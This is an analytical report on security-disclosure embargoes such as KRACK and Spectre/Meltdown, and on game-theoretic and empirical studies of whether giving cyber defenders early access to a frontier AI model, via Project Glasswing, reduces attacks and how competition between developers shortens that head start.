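Another message on the NYC*BUG (2017) list cites an OpenBSD developer's account that the project had accepted the first embargo reluctantly and did not accept the new terms. OpenBSD's patch gave its users 47 days of protection, but as a result the project would receive later warnings about future flaws. The patch did not bring the publication date forward. Waiting for every vendor to have a fix would have delayed publication further, since Ruckus, a maker of business Wi-Fi equipment, would not have one until at least 30 October, according to the same message.

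### Seven months of silence about Spectre and Meltdown

Modern processors save time by predicting what a program will do next and starting the work early, a technique called speculative execution. This leaves traces in the processor's fast memory, and the Spectre and Meltdown flaws let an attacker infer secrets from them. Cloud companies faced the greatest danger because they run programs from different customers on the same machine. Software could limit the damage, but fully removing most of the flaws required new chips.

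Project Zero told Intel and other companies about the flaws in June 2017. In a letter to Congress, Intel (2018) says that the team chose 9 January 2018 as the publication date after consulting the companies writing the fixes. Intel later gave computer makers and cloud providers what they needed to install those fixes, under confidentiality agreements that ended on the same date. Competing chip makers, including Intel, AMD and Arm, cooperated throughout, as did Microsoft, Apple and Google.

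Intel limited who knew about Meltdown and Spectre partly by keeping the companies it told apart. Gleixner (2019), in *Kernel hacking behind closed doors*, describes how developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, experienced this. Microsoft and Apple knew by August. The Linux companies Red Hat and SUSE learned in September but could not discuss the flaws with each other, and Intel gave each vendor a separate team. Intel told the kernel's processor specialists about part of Meltdown in October but did not tell them about Spectre until 21 December. Greg Kroah-Hartman, another leading kernel developer, said that the isolated companies each built a different solution, according to eWeek (2018). Intel did not let the companies talk to one another until the last week of December.

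The secret began to show in Linux development, which is done in public. In October, developers posted patches that separated the kernel's memory from that of ordinary programs. The change slowed computers down, yet developers were merging it in a hurry. Willison (2018) recounts that one observer saw signs of a security fix "being readied under pressure from a deadline". On 26 December an AMD engineer proposed leaving the protection off on AMD processors. Lendacky (2017), in *x86/cpu, x86/pti*, explained publicly that AMD's chips blocked the relevant memory references, "including speculative references", which pointed readers towards the flaw's mechanism. AMD had an ordinary engineering reason to say so, since the fix would have slowed its customers' computers unnecessarily. But it also competed with Intel for those customers, and a company whose products lack a flaw has less reason to stay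 quiet about it.

Google (2018) published on 3 January, earlier than planned, citing public reports and growing speculation. SecurityWeek likewise attributes the earlier date to experts who noticed system developers preparing patches for what looked like critical processor flaws.

### What the small circle cost

The early end of the embargo on Meltdown and Spectre caught many companies unprepared. FreeBSD, an open-source operating system, was late with its fixes because it had received a confidential briefing only in late December, according to *Response to Meltdown and Spectre* (Tetlow, 2018). The largest cloud providers had at least 60 days to prepare, according to Digital Journal, while smaller ones had none. Exoscale, in its *Update on Spectre and Meltdown mitigations*, blamed Intel for leaving "just about everybody in the dark". Several smaller competitors, including OVH, DigitalOcean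 and Linode, then shared what they knew with each other, and Amazon Web Services later joined them, DatacenterDynamics reports.

The US government also learned from the news. Intel had planned to brief governments before 9 January, but neither US-CERT, the government's computer emergency team, nor CERT/CC knew of the flaws until 3 January. Senator Bill Nelson complained that Intel had told customers, including Chinese ones, before it told the government (quoted in Bay News 9, 2018). In the Senate Commerce Committee's *House and Senate Leaders Request Follow Up on Spectre and Meltdown Vulnerabilities* (2018), the committee chairmen criticised the late notice given to companies that must test patches extensively.

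Intel said it had told only those who could help, arguing that a wider circle would not have produced fixes sooner and would have made a leak more likely. The risk of a leak is hard to dispute, but the claim about fixes looks weaker given how they turned out. Gleixner recalls three competing sets of Linux patches for Spectre, "all broken". Manion lists Intel updates that made computers unstable, a Windows patch that let any user read the kernel's memory, and another that stopped some AMD machines from starting. Some of these failures came from the difficulty of the problem, but Manion also blames the lack of lead time.

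Manion nonetheless called the process "reasonably successful", because large companies cooperated and protected many users at once. He thought the companies had put too much weight on preventing a leak. CERT/CC, the coordinator they left out, has an interest in that judgement, but its record supports it. Manion knew of only a few leaks by organisations that CERT/CC had notified, in tens of thousands of cases over 30 years.

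Intel changed its practice within months. For L1TF, a related processor flaw disclosed in August 2018, it let all the parties talk to one another, according to Gleixner's *Handling of embargoed security issues* (2018). The kernel developers then wrote standing rules. They could not sign confidentiality agreements because the Linux community is not a legal body, so they used a pledge instead. The Linux kernel documentation's *Embargoed hardware issues* states that anyone who breaks the pledge loses access to the current case and to future ones. Rival chip makers, including Intel, AMD, Arm and Qualcomm, have appointed contacts to help with the process.

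### Rules for larger groups

In June 2017, the month Intel learned of Spectre, the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), an international association, published guidelines for multi-party disclosure. It advised companies to establish contacts before a crisis, prepare a response to an early leak, and use a coordinator when a case is too large for the finder. CERT/CC advises notifying the vendors whose own code or chips contain the flaw first, then those who build the affected parts into other products. In rare cases, major service providers and operators of critical infrastructure also need warning before the public. A vendor known to release fixes quickly may be told only shortly before publication, as Vanhoef decided for OpenBSD.

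Vultron, a protocol that CERT/CC proposed in 2022, turns such practices into formal steps that different organisations' systems could follow. Each participant separately tracks its handling of the report, the status of the embargo, and the state of the flaw, including whether a fix exists and whether attacks have begun. An embargo needs the participants' agreement, and any of them can propose a new date. If they want different dates, they start with the earliest and negotiate an extension. The embargo ends if the flaw becomes public or attacks begin, but Vultron cannot force participants to keep to it until then. Under these rules, October would have been a proposed extension of the KRACK embargo, and the other participants would have seen OpenBSD's refusal before relying on the later date.

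Secrecy weakens quickly as a group grows. Suppose that each organisation has a chance of 1 in 1,000 of leaking in any week, independently of the others. If *n* organisations keep a secret for *w* weeks, the chance that it holds is

0.999^(*n* × *w*)

Ten organisations have about a 77% chance of keeping a secret for 26 weeks. A hundred have about a 7% chance, and would have to publish after 2.6 weeks to restore the 77% chance. This arithmetic underlies Manion's advice that cases involving more organisations need shorter embargoes. Real groups are less uniform. CERT kept the DNS flaw secret among many vendors partly by telling most of them later, and Matasano, which revealed it, had no DNS software of its own to fix.

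Vendors' speeds also vary more in a larger group, so more finished patches wait for the slowest vendor. Outsiders can also end an embargo, even if no member leaks. In October 2026, Amazon Web Services reported attempts to exploit a flaw in PHP, a language behind many websites, before its public disclosure, but was unsure whether any had succeeded on real systems (Syed and Khan, 2026, *PHP2Shell and the Future of AI-Discovered Vulnerability Disclosure*).

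### Competitors that exchange information continuously

An embargo ends once the patch is out, but security companies face the same attackers every day. Each company sees only the attacks on its own customers and could protect them better with its rivals' data. However, each company's data is also part of what it sells. Fortinet, McAfee, Palo Alto Networks and Symantec still founded the Cyber Threat Alliance in 2014 to share attack data. Cisco and Check Point joined when the alliance became a separate non-profit organisation in 2017.

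In 2003, the economists Lawrence Gordon, Martin Loeb and William Lucyshyn described the main obstacle to sharing security information. In their model, sharing lets companies reach a given level of security at lower cost, but each would prefer to use what the others provide and contribute nothing. If they all do this, the exchange fails and companies spend less on security than would be best for the group.

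The alliance addresses this by requiring members to supply a minimum amount of threat data as a condition of membership, and it scores what they submit. Suppose, using invented figures, that an alliance has 30 members, that each member's data is worth 1 to every other member, and that providing data reduces a member's own gain by 5. Without the rule, a member that contributes gains 29 − 5 = 24, while one that only takes gains 29. With the rule, a contributor still gains 24, but a member that contributes nothing gains 0. The rule turns a prisoner's dilemma into a choice in which members do better by contributing, provided that the alliance can tell useful data from padding.

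Members also warn one another before publishing some of their research. In May 2018 Cisco's researchers briefed the alliance about VPNFilter, malware that had infected at least 500,000 routers and storage devices. They did this before announcing it publicly, so rival firms could prepare protection for their customers. Cisco gave up a little exclusivity but still received public credit for the discovery.

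Competition need not discourage such sharing. In a 2005 model by Esther Gal-Or and Anindya Ghose, sharing is more valuable when companies' products are closer substitutes, which seems to contradict the free-rider argument. Customers in the model buy more when they trust the products' security, so shared information can raise demand for both companies and ease the pressure to cut prices. Sharing by one company also encourages the other to share and to invest more in security. Gordon and his colleagues left out the effect on sales and prices. Which model fits depends on whether customers reward the whole industry for better security or simply move to the safest company.

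AI developers do not yet routinely share reports of flaws in their own systems, even though a trick that defeats one model's safeguards often works on others. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents. Eight coordinated in some way with other organisations, but recipients did not share reports by default, so a researcher who found a flaw affecting several developers had to report it to each one separately.

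### When the secret is a product

The vendors kept selling the flawed products throughout these embargoes. Intel sold processors for seven months after it learned of Spectre and Meltdown, and keeping the flaws secret protected its sales as well as its customers. An AI developer that holds back a model gives up sales of that model, so the commercial interest that helped to keep Intel quiet gives the developer a reason to release it.

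The vendors also needed one another. Intel, which makes components, told Congress that it depended on its customers to get security updates to users. The DNS companies needed a fix that would work across the whole internet. A vendor that didn't cooperate risked losing help with the current flaw and warning of the next, as OpenBSD found. An AI developer, by contrast, can launch a model without its rivals' help, and being excluded from their future discussions would harm it much less than being excluded from reports about flaws in its own product.

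The vendors could end an embargo once the patch was finished, and they could set a date by estimating how long the work would take. No single patch makes it safe to sell a model that finds flaws, so developers would have to agree on some other measure, such as a fixed number of weeks or the share of critical systems repaired. Each would have a reason to prefer the measure that suited its own launch.

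Withholding a model is in one respect easier to monitor than keeping a flaw secret. The people involved in Heartbleed never settled how Cloudflare had learned of the flaw, but a commercial launch is public and everyone knows which company is behind it. Rivals that would all rather wait can therefore see whether the others are waiting. This visibility would not stop a rival that earns more by launching alone.

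## Does giving defenders a new model first make software safer?

A head start is worthwhile only if defenders use the time to find flaws, write fixes and persuade users to install them before attackers have a comparable tool. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) argued for "differential access", giving cyber defenders better AI tools than other people can get, and described ways to promote access, manage it or deny it by default. In 2026 researchers modelled this idea as a mathematical game. Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview, then provided data on what a group of defenders did with a head start.

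### A game between a developer, a defender and an attacker

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) treats the decision as a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a move and the others respond to it. The developer moves first. It has a new model that is better than the last one at both attack and defence, and it chooses a window *W*, the number of rounds for which only the defender can use the model. The game lasts 48 rounds, each representing a week. If *W* is 0, both sides get the model in the first week. If *W* is 12, the defender gets it in the first week and the attacker in the thirteenth. The developer can also withhold the model from both sides for the whole game.

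The defender and the attacker then race over each flaw. The defender has to find it, then write, test and ship a patch. About 11% of users then install the patch each week, so it takes nine weeks to reach everyone. The researchers based this on a figure of 63 days for the software industry's average repair time. The attacker only has to find the flaw and write an exploit, and can then strike every week until all users have the patch. Once the patch is out, the attacker can also use patch diffing to skip the search.

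Each player attempts one step a week on one flaw. The chance of success depends on which model the player has, and a player that fails can try again the next week. The defender's loss from an attack is 1 if nobody has installed the patch, 0.6 if 40% of users have, and 0 once everyone has.

The developer's payoff is

*U*(*W*) = *u*(*W*) − *c* × *ℓ*(*W*)

where *u*(*W*) is the defender's welfare, *c* is what each week of delay costs the developer, and *ℓ*(*W*) is the number of weeks for which the attacker goes without the model. Welfare is the expected damage from attacks with a minus sign, less a small charge for each step the defender takes. It can therefore never rise above zero. The delay *ℓ* is 0 for an immediate release, *W* for a head start, and 48 if nobody gets the model. For every possible *W*, the researchers worked out how the defender and attacker would play if both played as well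 as possible, and then picked the *W* with the highest payoff.

### The gap between the two sides matters more than their level

A step that succeeds with probability *p* each week takes 1/*p* weeks on average. Landolt and colleagues put the weekly chance of success for players using Mythos Preview at 31% for finding a flaw, 26% for writing an exploit, 31% for writing a patch and 37% for testing it. An attacker therefore needs 1/0.31 + 1/0.26, or about 7 weeks, to have a working exploit. A defender needs 1/0.31 + 1/0.31 + 1/0.37 + 1, or about 10 weeks, to ship a patch. The table repeats this calculation for all five models in the study, assuming both sides use the same model on a single flaw.

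| Model both sides use | Weeks until the attacker has an exploit | Weeks until the defender ships a patch |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39.3 | 34.7 |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 22.6 | 21.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 14.2 | 15.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11.7 | 13.2 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.1 | 10.2 |

In the full game, giving both sides a better model leads to more attacks. The attack frequency rises from 0.27 with GPT-4o to 0.34 with Mythos Preview, while the defender's welfare hardly changes (−13.79 to −13.22). If the defender has Mythos Preview and the attacker still has Opus 4.6, the attack frequency falls to 0.26 and the defender's welfare improves to −9.47. Landolt and colleagues conclude that a better model protects the defender only if it is more capable than the attacker's.

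The study attributes the attacker's advantage under equal access to the defender's longer path. That can only be part of the explanation, because the path was just as long with GPT-4o, yet the defender finished first with that model. The study estimates that exploit writing became 6.5 times as likely to succeed between GPT-4o and Mythos Preview, compared with 3.4 times for patch writing and 3.1 times for patch testing. Installation did not speed up. A future model that improved patching more than exploitation could therefore help the defender even if both sides got it on the same day.

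The average times also allow a rough estimate of how much a head start helps. Under equal access to Mythos Preview, an attacker has three weeks to exploit the flaw before the patch ships, and another nine weeks while the number of unpatched machines shrinks. That is equivalent to about 7.6 weeks of attacks on a wholly unpatched population. An attacker limited to Opus 4.6 is ready a week and a half after the patch ships, which reduces the total to about 3.1 weeks. All of the remaining damage comes from slow installation, since only about a sixth of users have the patch when the attacks start. If users installed patches twice as fast, the total would fall to about 1 week.

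Withholding the model from everyone creates no gap in access between attackers and defenders, because both keep using Opus 4.6. The developer bears the losses from a 48-week delay. The defender would still benefit somewhat, because the attacker's lead in the table is half as long with Opus 4.6 as with Mythos Preview. But in the game, the developer does better by giving defenders the model than by leaving it unused.

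A second model partly supports the argument about the gap. *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Yun, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) treats open flaws as a queue. A flaw joins the queue when someone creates or discovers it, and leaves when a defender patches it or an attacker exploits it. If AI makes new flaws arrive four times as fast and also makes attackers and defenders four times as fast, successful exploits rise from 2.06 to 8.24 per unit of time, but the share of flaws that attackers exploit before defenders patch them stays at 41%. If defenders do not speed up, exploits rise to 13.23 and the attackers' share rises to 66%. Speeding everything up equally therefore brings attacks sooner without changing the attackers' share, and if software contains a limited number of flaws, it would also use them up sooner.

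### How long should the head start last?

Landolt and colleagues find that the best window for the upgrade from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview is 12 weeks if there is one flaw to fix and 24 weeks if there are two. The second flaw probably adds so much time because the defender can take only one step a week. Compared with immediate release, the 24-week window lowers the attack frequency from 0.34 to 0.27 and improves the defender's welfare by 3.48.

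The researchers also repeated the one-flaw calculation 150 times for each new model, varying the success rates within their margin of uncertainty.

| New model | How often a head start was best | Median best window | Average fall in attack frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o4-mini | 87% | 25 weeks | 41% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 85% | 19 weeks | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80% | 11 weeks | 14% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 95% | 12 weeks | 23% |

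The best head start is close to the time the defender needs to ship a patch with the new model. That time fell from 21 weeks with o4-mini to 10 with Mythos Preview, so faster defenders seem to need a shorter head start. For Mythos Preview, the best head start was between 9 and 15 weeks in most runs.

The length of the window also depends on the developer's loss from delaying release, for which there are no public data. Landolt and colleagues tried a range of values and settled on 0.05 per week, where 1 is the defender's loss from a week of attacks on a wholly unpatched flaw. At that rate, the developer loses 1.2 over 24 weeks, well below the gain of 3.48. If the weekly loss were more than about 0.145, the 24-week window would be worse for the developer than immediate release, although a shorter one might still be better.

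The payoff formula also assumes that the developer cares about the defender's losses as much as the defender does. In Arora, Telang and Xu's model of disclosure deadlines, by contrast, software vendors bore only a fraction of their users' losses. If an AI developer counted a quarter of the defender's losses as its own, it would gain 0.87 from a 24-week window but lose 1.2 by waiting, so it would rather release at once than wait that long. Landolt and colleagues accept that a developer's chosen window can be shorter than the best one for society, and they leave closing that gap to later work.

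### How reliable are the game's numbers?

Nobody has measured the weekly success rates behind these results. Landolt and colleagues estimated them by having OpenAI's GPT-5.1 play five experts, including a malware specialist, a threat analyst and a compliance officer. Each simulated expert turned benchmark results into weekly probabilities, and the researchers used the disagreements among the five to judge how uncertain the rates were. But five copies of one model can easily share a mistake, so the figures of 80% to 95% probably make the case for a head start look more certain than it is.

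The panel thought that AI was better at writing and testing patches than at writing exploits. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (Heldt, Turk et al., 2026), which shares two authors with the game, measured both skills. It gave AI agents 209 publicly known memory errors and asked them to exploit each one and, separately, to repair it. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 201 attacks and 178 repairs, and Claude Opus 4.7 in 167 attacks and 120 repairs. Only the older GPT-5.3-Codex did better at repair, with 175 repairs against 161 attacks, and that difference could be due to chance. The study also tested seven agent systems in five software environments whose solutions were not public. Repair scored higher in two environments and attack in three.

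A patch in the game always works, but many repairs in these experiments did not last. After a defending agent had stopped the first exploit, another exploit succeeded in 92 of 524 test periods. In a separate series of contests, the attacker won 115 of the 117 rounds in which the defender had changed the code. The attacker also won a round if the repair broke the program, and the same agents continued from one round to the next, so this result is less alarming than it sounds. Human engineers would also normally review such a patch before shipping it. Even so, Heldt and colleagues' results suggest that defending software takes longer than the game assumes. Equal access would then be more dangerous than in the game, and a head start would have to last longer to give the same protection.

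Patching times also vary more than they do in the game. Yun and colleagues studied more than 4,400 flaws in 260 open-source projects and found that very long delays were much more common than they would be if the chance of a fix were the same every week. A 12-week window can be long enough to fix the average flaw and still end long before maintainers fix the slowest ones.

The game's other simplifications bias its results in different directions. The defender can see exactly how far the attacker has got, which makes defence too easy. The attacker strikes regardless of the cost, which overstates the damage. The game has at most three flaws and a single defender, although companies differ in how well they use a new model. It also has only one developer, so no rival can end the head start by releasing a similar model in week 3. The game therefore supports the claim that a head start can protect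 defenders, but a developer can't use it to work out how many weeks to wait.

### What thirteen companies did with Mythos Preview

*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) uses Project Glasswing to measure the effect of early access. It compares 13 organisations that had Mythos Preview (the launch partners, Anthropic, and IBM, which joined in May 2026) with 267 Chinese companies that could not use it, because Anthropic bars Chinese-owned companies from all its models. The Chinese companies had their own, weaker AI tools. On a test of exploit writing, Mythos Preview scored 57.2 and the Chinese model GLM-5.2 scored 21.4.

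The comparison runs from October 2025 to September 2026, six months on either side of the launch. Mosk counted the flaws each company disclosed every month and asked whether the Glasswing group's count grew faster after April than the Chinese group's. If disclosures had doubled in both groups, the estimated effect would have been zero. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes any constant difference between the groups, such as Microsoft always publishing more flaws than a maker of home routers.

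The Glasswing companies' disclosures rose by about 120% relative to the Chinese companies'. They had been publishing 29 flaws a month each, and the estimate implies about 36 more. Disclosures of high-impact flaws, which allow the most damage, rose by about 150%. Disclosures of flaws that are found by understanding what the software is supposed to do, such as a missing permission check, rose as much as those of memory errors, which AI can confirm by making a program crash.

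Several details suggest that these were new discoveries. The number of each company's published flaws found by its own team rose from about 4 per month before the launch to 32 per month afterwards. The median time between reserving a CVE number and publishing the flaw fell from 75 days to 22, whereas a company clearing old reports would have published flaws that had waited a long time. Mosk found no effect in the same test with an imaginary launch in April 2025.

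### Were Chinese companies a fair comparison?

Chinese companies are a useful comparison because they could never get the model, but they differ from the Glasswing group in other ways. Most are much smaller, and five of them, led by the router makers Tenda and TOTOLINK, account for about two thirds of the Chinese group's flaws. When Mosk limited the comparison to 27 well-known Chinese technology companies, the estimated increase fell from 120% to about 90%.

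The Chinese companies also publish under different rules. Chinese law requires vendors to report flaws to a ministry within two days and forbids researchers to publish details before a fix is available. Those rules date from 2021, so they could bias the result only if the authorities had tightened them around the launch. Mosk found no sign of this, as the Chinese companies' disclosures rose from 157 to 193 a month. VulDB, an independent body that issues many of the CVE numbers for Chinese products, issued 172 in April but only 18 in July, before recovering in August. That dip would have made the Glasswing companies' rise look somewhat larger in those months.

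Mosk also compared the Glasswing group with 26 large companies outside China and found an increase of only about 40%, with weaker evidence for it. This comparison stops at the end of May because Anthropic gave about 150 more organisations access in June and did not name them. It leaves out the months when the Glasswing companies' disclosures rose most.

Some of the 26 companies may also have had the model already. Anthropic had given it to more than 40 unnamed organisations at launch. In its May update, Anthropic wrote that Cloudflare had found 2,000 bugs with Mythos Preview and that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. Both companies are in Mosk's comparison group. If companies with access are counted as companies without it, the estimated effect of access will be too small.

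Counts of published flaws can also miss bugs that a company has found. Cloudflare published no flaws in April or May, although it had found 400 bugs of high or critical severity. A cloud company can repair its own servers without telling customers to install anything, so many of its fixes may never get a CVE record.

It is harder to tell how much of the increase the model itself caused. The Chinese companies also lacked access to Anthropic's earlier models, and once Mosk separated the effect of Claude Opus 4.6, which went on sale in February, the increase linked to Mythos Preview fell to about 63%. The partners also received usage credits from Anthropic, and Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) points out that older models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent as much on running them. In curl's heavily checked code, which several AI tools had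 already searched, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

Other developers were also helping defenders by then. Epoch AI (2026) noted that both Anthropic and OpenAI were running programmes to secure critical software. It counted about 2,500 serious flaws published by notable organisations in July, about five times the monthly record before Mythos Preview. The estimates from 40% to 120% all suggest a substantial increase, but they measure the combined effect of a stronger model, free use of it and a deadline that made searching urgent.

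### Did the companies fix flaws as quickly as before?

The increase in reported flaws could have overwhelmed the engineers who write patches. To check, Mosk looked at how quickly vendors fixed flaws reported to them by the Zero Day Initiative. Compared with other vendors, Glasswing companies were no slower after the launch than before, and the data rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. Debian, Red Hat and other organisations that package Linux and open-source software for users took a median of one day to pass on fixes for flaws in Glasswing companies' software, the same as before the launch.

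These measures leave out unpatched flaws, because vendors usually do not disclose them. Anthropic reported in May that it and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity within a month. Mosk's estimate comes to only about 470 extra disclosures a month for the whole group. Even if many of the 10,000 were duplicates or false alarms, most of the findings were not yet public. Anthropic said that checking and patching flaws, rather than finding them, had become the limit on progress.

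In the game, too, repair mattered most. When Landolt and colleagues varied the success rates one at a time, attack success and the defender's welfare depended most on how quickly the defender could test and write patches. If a head start helped companies find flaws but left them short of engineers to fix them, the flaws would therefore sit unpatched for much of that time.

### Outside researchers turned to other code

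Outside researchers who earn bug bounties had no access to Mythos Preview and suddenly had to compete with company teams that did. Mosk followed 7,237 of these researchers who had received credit for at least one flaw in 2024. After the launch, those who had worked only on Glasswing companies' code reported 57% fewer flaws in that code than expected from a comparison with researchers without that history. They reported about two and a half times as many as expected in the code of other vendors outside China, and they were no more likely to stop working.

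This could spread some of the benefit to companies that did not have the model, because their products received more attention from skilled people. But the effect per person is small. Researchers who had done most of their work on Glasswing code each reported about one fewer flaw in it every two years. The decline may also have started before the launch, since their reports on that code were already declining slowly in 2025.

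Outside reports to the Glasswing companies roughly tripled, mostly because of people who had received no credit in 2024. Mosk does not establish why these newcomers arrived. Better public AI models may have made it easier to start. If so, some of the increase in disclosures had little to do with who had access to Mythos Preview.

### Did attackers exploit fewer flaws?

Finding more flaws makes users safer only if attackers would otherwise have used some of them. Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of the Glasswing companies' flaws within a month of publication. After the launch, that share fell by about two thirds relative to the Chinese companies. The share that attackers were already exploiting on the day of publication fell by about 70% by the same comparison, or by about 60% when Mosk compared the Glasswing companies with the 26 large companies outside China instead.

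The number of exploited flaws did not change after the launch. The Glasswing companies together still disclosed about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers exploited within three months. If a company publishes 100 flaws and attackers use 2, and it then publishes 200 and attackers still use 2, the exploited share halves even though attackers are doing the same thing as before. Mosk calls this dilution, and describes the fall in the exploited share as suggestive rather than established.

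The extra disclosures did not bring extra attacks, which is still good news. The new flaws seemed as attractive to attackers as earlier ones, since an industry scoring system that predicts exploitation gave them similar scores. The number of flaws with public exploit code rose by about two thirds relative to the 26 large companies, roughly in line with disclosures. Attackers therefore had more flaws to exploit but did not visibly exploit more of them, perhaps because they lacked the time or already had enough ways to break in.

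A fall in the number of flaws that attackers exploit before anyone else knows of them would be stronger evidence for a head start. That number has not fallen so far, but six months may be too short to see a change. The Glasswing companies have only about four such cases a month, and attackers probably developed many of those exploits before the launch. The records also date each attack from when it was first reported, which can be long after it began.

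### What would have happened if everyone had got the model?

The game predicts that a 24-week window would reduce attacks by about a fifth, a fall that would be hard to detect in data of this kind. Mosk's estimate of the change in the number of exploited flaws, relative to the large companies outside China, has a margin of error that runs from a fall of about two thirds to a rise of nearly two fifths. That range includes both the game's prediction and no effect.

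The two studies also make different comparisons. Landolt and colleagues compare giving defenders a model before attackers with giving it to both at once. In Mosk's data, attackers never had Mythos Preview, whichever company they attacked, so the study measures what defenders gain from having the model. It can't measure what they would have lost if Anthropic had sold it to everyone on 7 April. Avoiding that loss is the main reason for a developer to wait, and the evidence for it still comes from modelling and from tests of what AI can do, such as how quickly Mythos Preview turned Firefox patches into exploits.

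The two studies also don't test whether users can keep up with more patches. The game assumes that installation takes nine weeks however many patches arrive, and Mosk does not observe whether anyone installed them. The number of patches was growing quickly. According to Anthropic, one release from Palo Alto Networks, a security company in the programme, contained more than five times as many as usual. A hospital that can update its scanners only a few times a year may fall further behind when vendors publish twice as many fixes. Mosk counted exploitation for at most three months after publication, so an attack that first used one of these flaws a year later would not appear in the results.

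## Why might competition shorten the time a developer is willing to wait?

The developer in Landolt and colleagues' game could choose a head start of 12 or 24 weeks because no rival could end it. A real developer that waits risks losing a few weeks of sales and also losing customers to a competitor with a similar model.

### A race in which caution costs position

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of this pressure. In the model, *n* teams race to build the first very powerful AI, and each can get ahead by taking fewer precautions. Each team is randomly assigned a capability between 0 and *μ*, then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise ends in disaster.

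A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the team's enmity. When *e* is 0, the team does not care who wins, and when *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. Cutting safety by a small amount *ε* raises a team's chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e*. The cut also makes disaster more likely if the team would have won anyway, which costs it *ε*/*n*. These effects balance when

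*s* = *μ*/(*e* × *n*)

or at complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. With more rivals, each team is less likely to win, so it has less to lose by making its own victory more dangerous.

The table uses the paper's formulas to work out the chance of disaster when *μ* is 2 and enmity is 1.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
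| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

In this model, the race is more dangerous when teams know more about each other's capabilities. When every team's capability is public, the leading team sets its safety level at its lead over the second team divided by *e*. A leader that sees a rival close behind therefore takes fewer precautions, to stay in front, than one with a large lead.

More rivals do not always raise the risk. If each team knows its own capability but not its rivals', only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals. With *μ* at 5 and enmity at 0.5, the chance of disaster falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five.

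For an AI model that can find and exploit software flaws, taking fewer precautions means releasing it before defenders are ready. The race model probably overstates the pressure to do that, because it has a single winner, whereas AI developers release new models every few months and the lead can change. But it also assumes that a disaster eliminates the winner's entire gain. An AI developer bears only part of the damage when attackers use its model, so it has less reason to be careful than the teams in the race model.

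The race model's result about information is compatible with the stag hunt, in which good information helps hunters cooperate, because the two models involve different information. A developer in the stag hunt needs to know whether its rival will wait, whereas in the race it learns how close its rival is. A developer could reveal its release plans without revealing much about its progress.

Anthropic faced a related choice in November 2026, when the evaluator METR published a review of the company's research. METR found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Anthropic withheld many of the details because, its co-founder Sam McCandlish said, they were commercially sensitive and might show others how to go faster. In the race model, however, rivals become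 less careful merely by learning where everyone stands, and they could already learn something about that from METR's headline finding.

### When is it rational to hold back?

Askell and colleagues accept that competition can make companies less careful, but they think people can change how strong the pressure is. They identify five conditions that make companies more willing to cooperate.

| Condition | What it means for developers deciding whether to wait |
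|---|---|
| High trust | Each expects the others to wait |
| Shared upside | All gain a lot if everyone waits |
| Low exposure | A developer that waits alone loses little |
| Low advantage | A developer that releases alone gains little |
| Shared downside | All lose a lot if nobody waits |

Some of these competitive pressures depend on beliefs, which can be wrong. Askell and colleagues suggest correcting the belief that developers can ignore safety and security risks without harm. They also think people focus too much on who gains more and overestimate how much developers' interests conflict. In the race model, believing that a rival's success would be a disaster has the same effect as real enmity. Reducing enmity from 1 to 0.5 lowers the chance of disaster among five fully informed teams from 67% to 45%.

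However, better understanding cannot remove a real commercial advantage. If a developer would earn more by releasing first, explaining the situation more clearly may only make it release sooner.

### Two developers with equal models

The following example uses invented numbers. Developers A and B have equally capable models. Defenders already have access, and their head start ends when either company releases its model to everyone. Each week that both wait is worth *b* to each company, because its customers suffer fewer attacks and it gets less of the blame, but also costs each company *c* in lost sales. If only one company has released its model, the company still waiting loses *g* to the other each week.

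The table gives A's payoff for one week when *b* is 5 and *c* is 2.

| | Formula | *g* = 1 | *g* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both wait | *b* − *c* | 3 | 3 |
| A waits, B has released | −*c* − *g* | −3 | −6 |
| A has released, B waits | *g* | 1 | 4 |
| Both have released | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the companies plan to wait 12 weeks. If A releases a week early, it gives up *b*, saves *c* and gains *g*. The plan is therefore stable if *b* is at least *c* + *g*.

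When *g* is 1, A would give up 5 to gain 3, so it keeps to the date as long as it expects B to do so. This is a stag hunt, so releasing at once is also stable, because neither company wants to wait alone. A should wait only if it thinks B is more than 60% likely to wait.

When *g* is 4, A would give up 5 to gain 6, so it prefers to release after 11 weeks. B can work this out, so it prefers to release after 10, which makes A prefer 9, and so on until neither waits at all. Both companies get 0, although waiting 12 weeks would have given each 36. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it arises whenever *b* lies between *c* and *c* + *g*.

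How quickly B can respond also matters. If B could not release until the 12 weeks were over, A would do best to release on the first day and collect 48.

The fixed end date also contributes to the problem, because there is no later cooperation to protect in the final week. Suppose instead that after each week there is a probability *q* that another week of waiting will be worthwhile, and that either company will release within a week if the other does. Continuing to wait is then worth

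3 + 3*q* + 3*q*² + … = 3/(1 − *q*)

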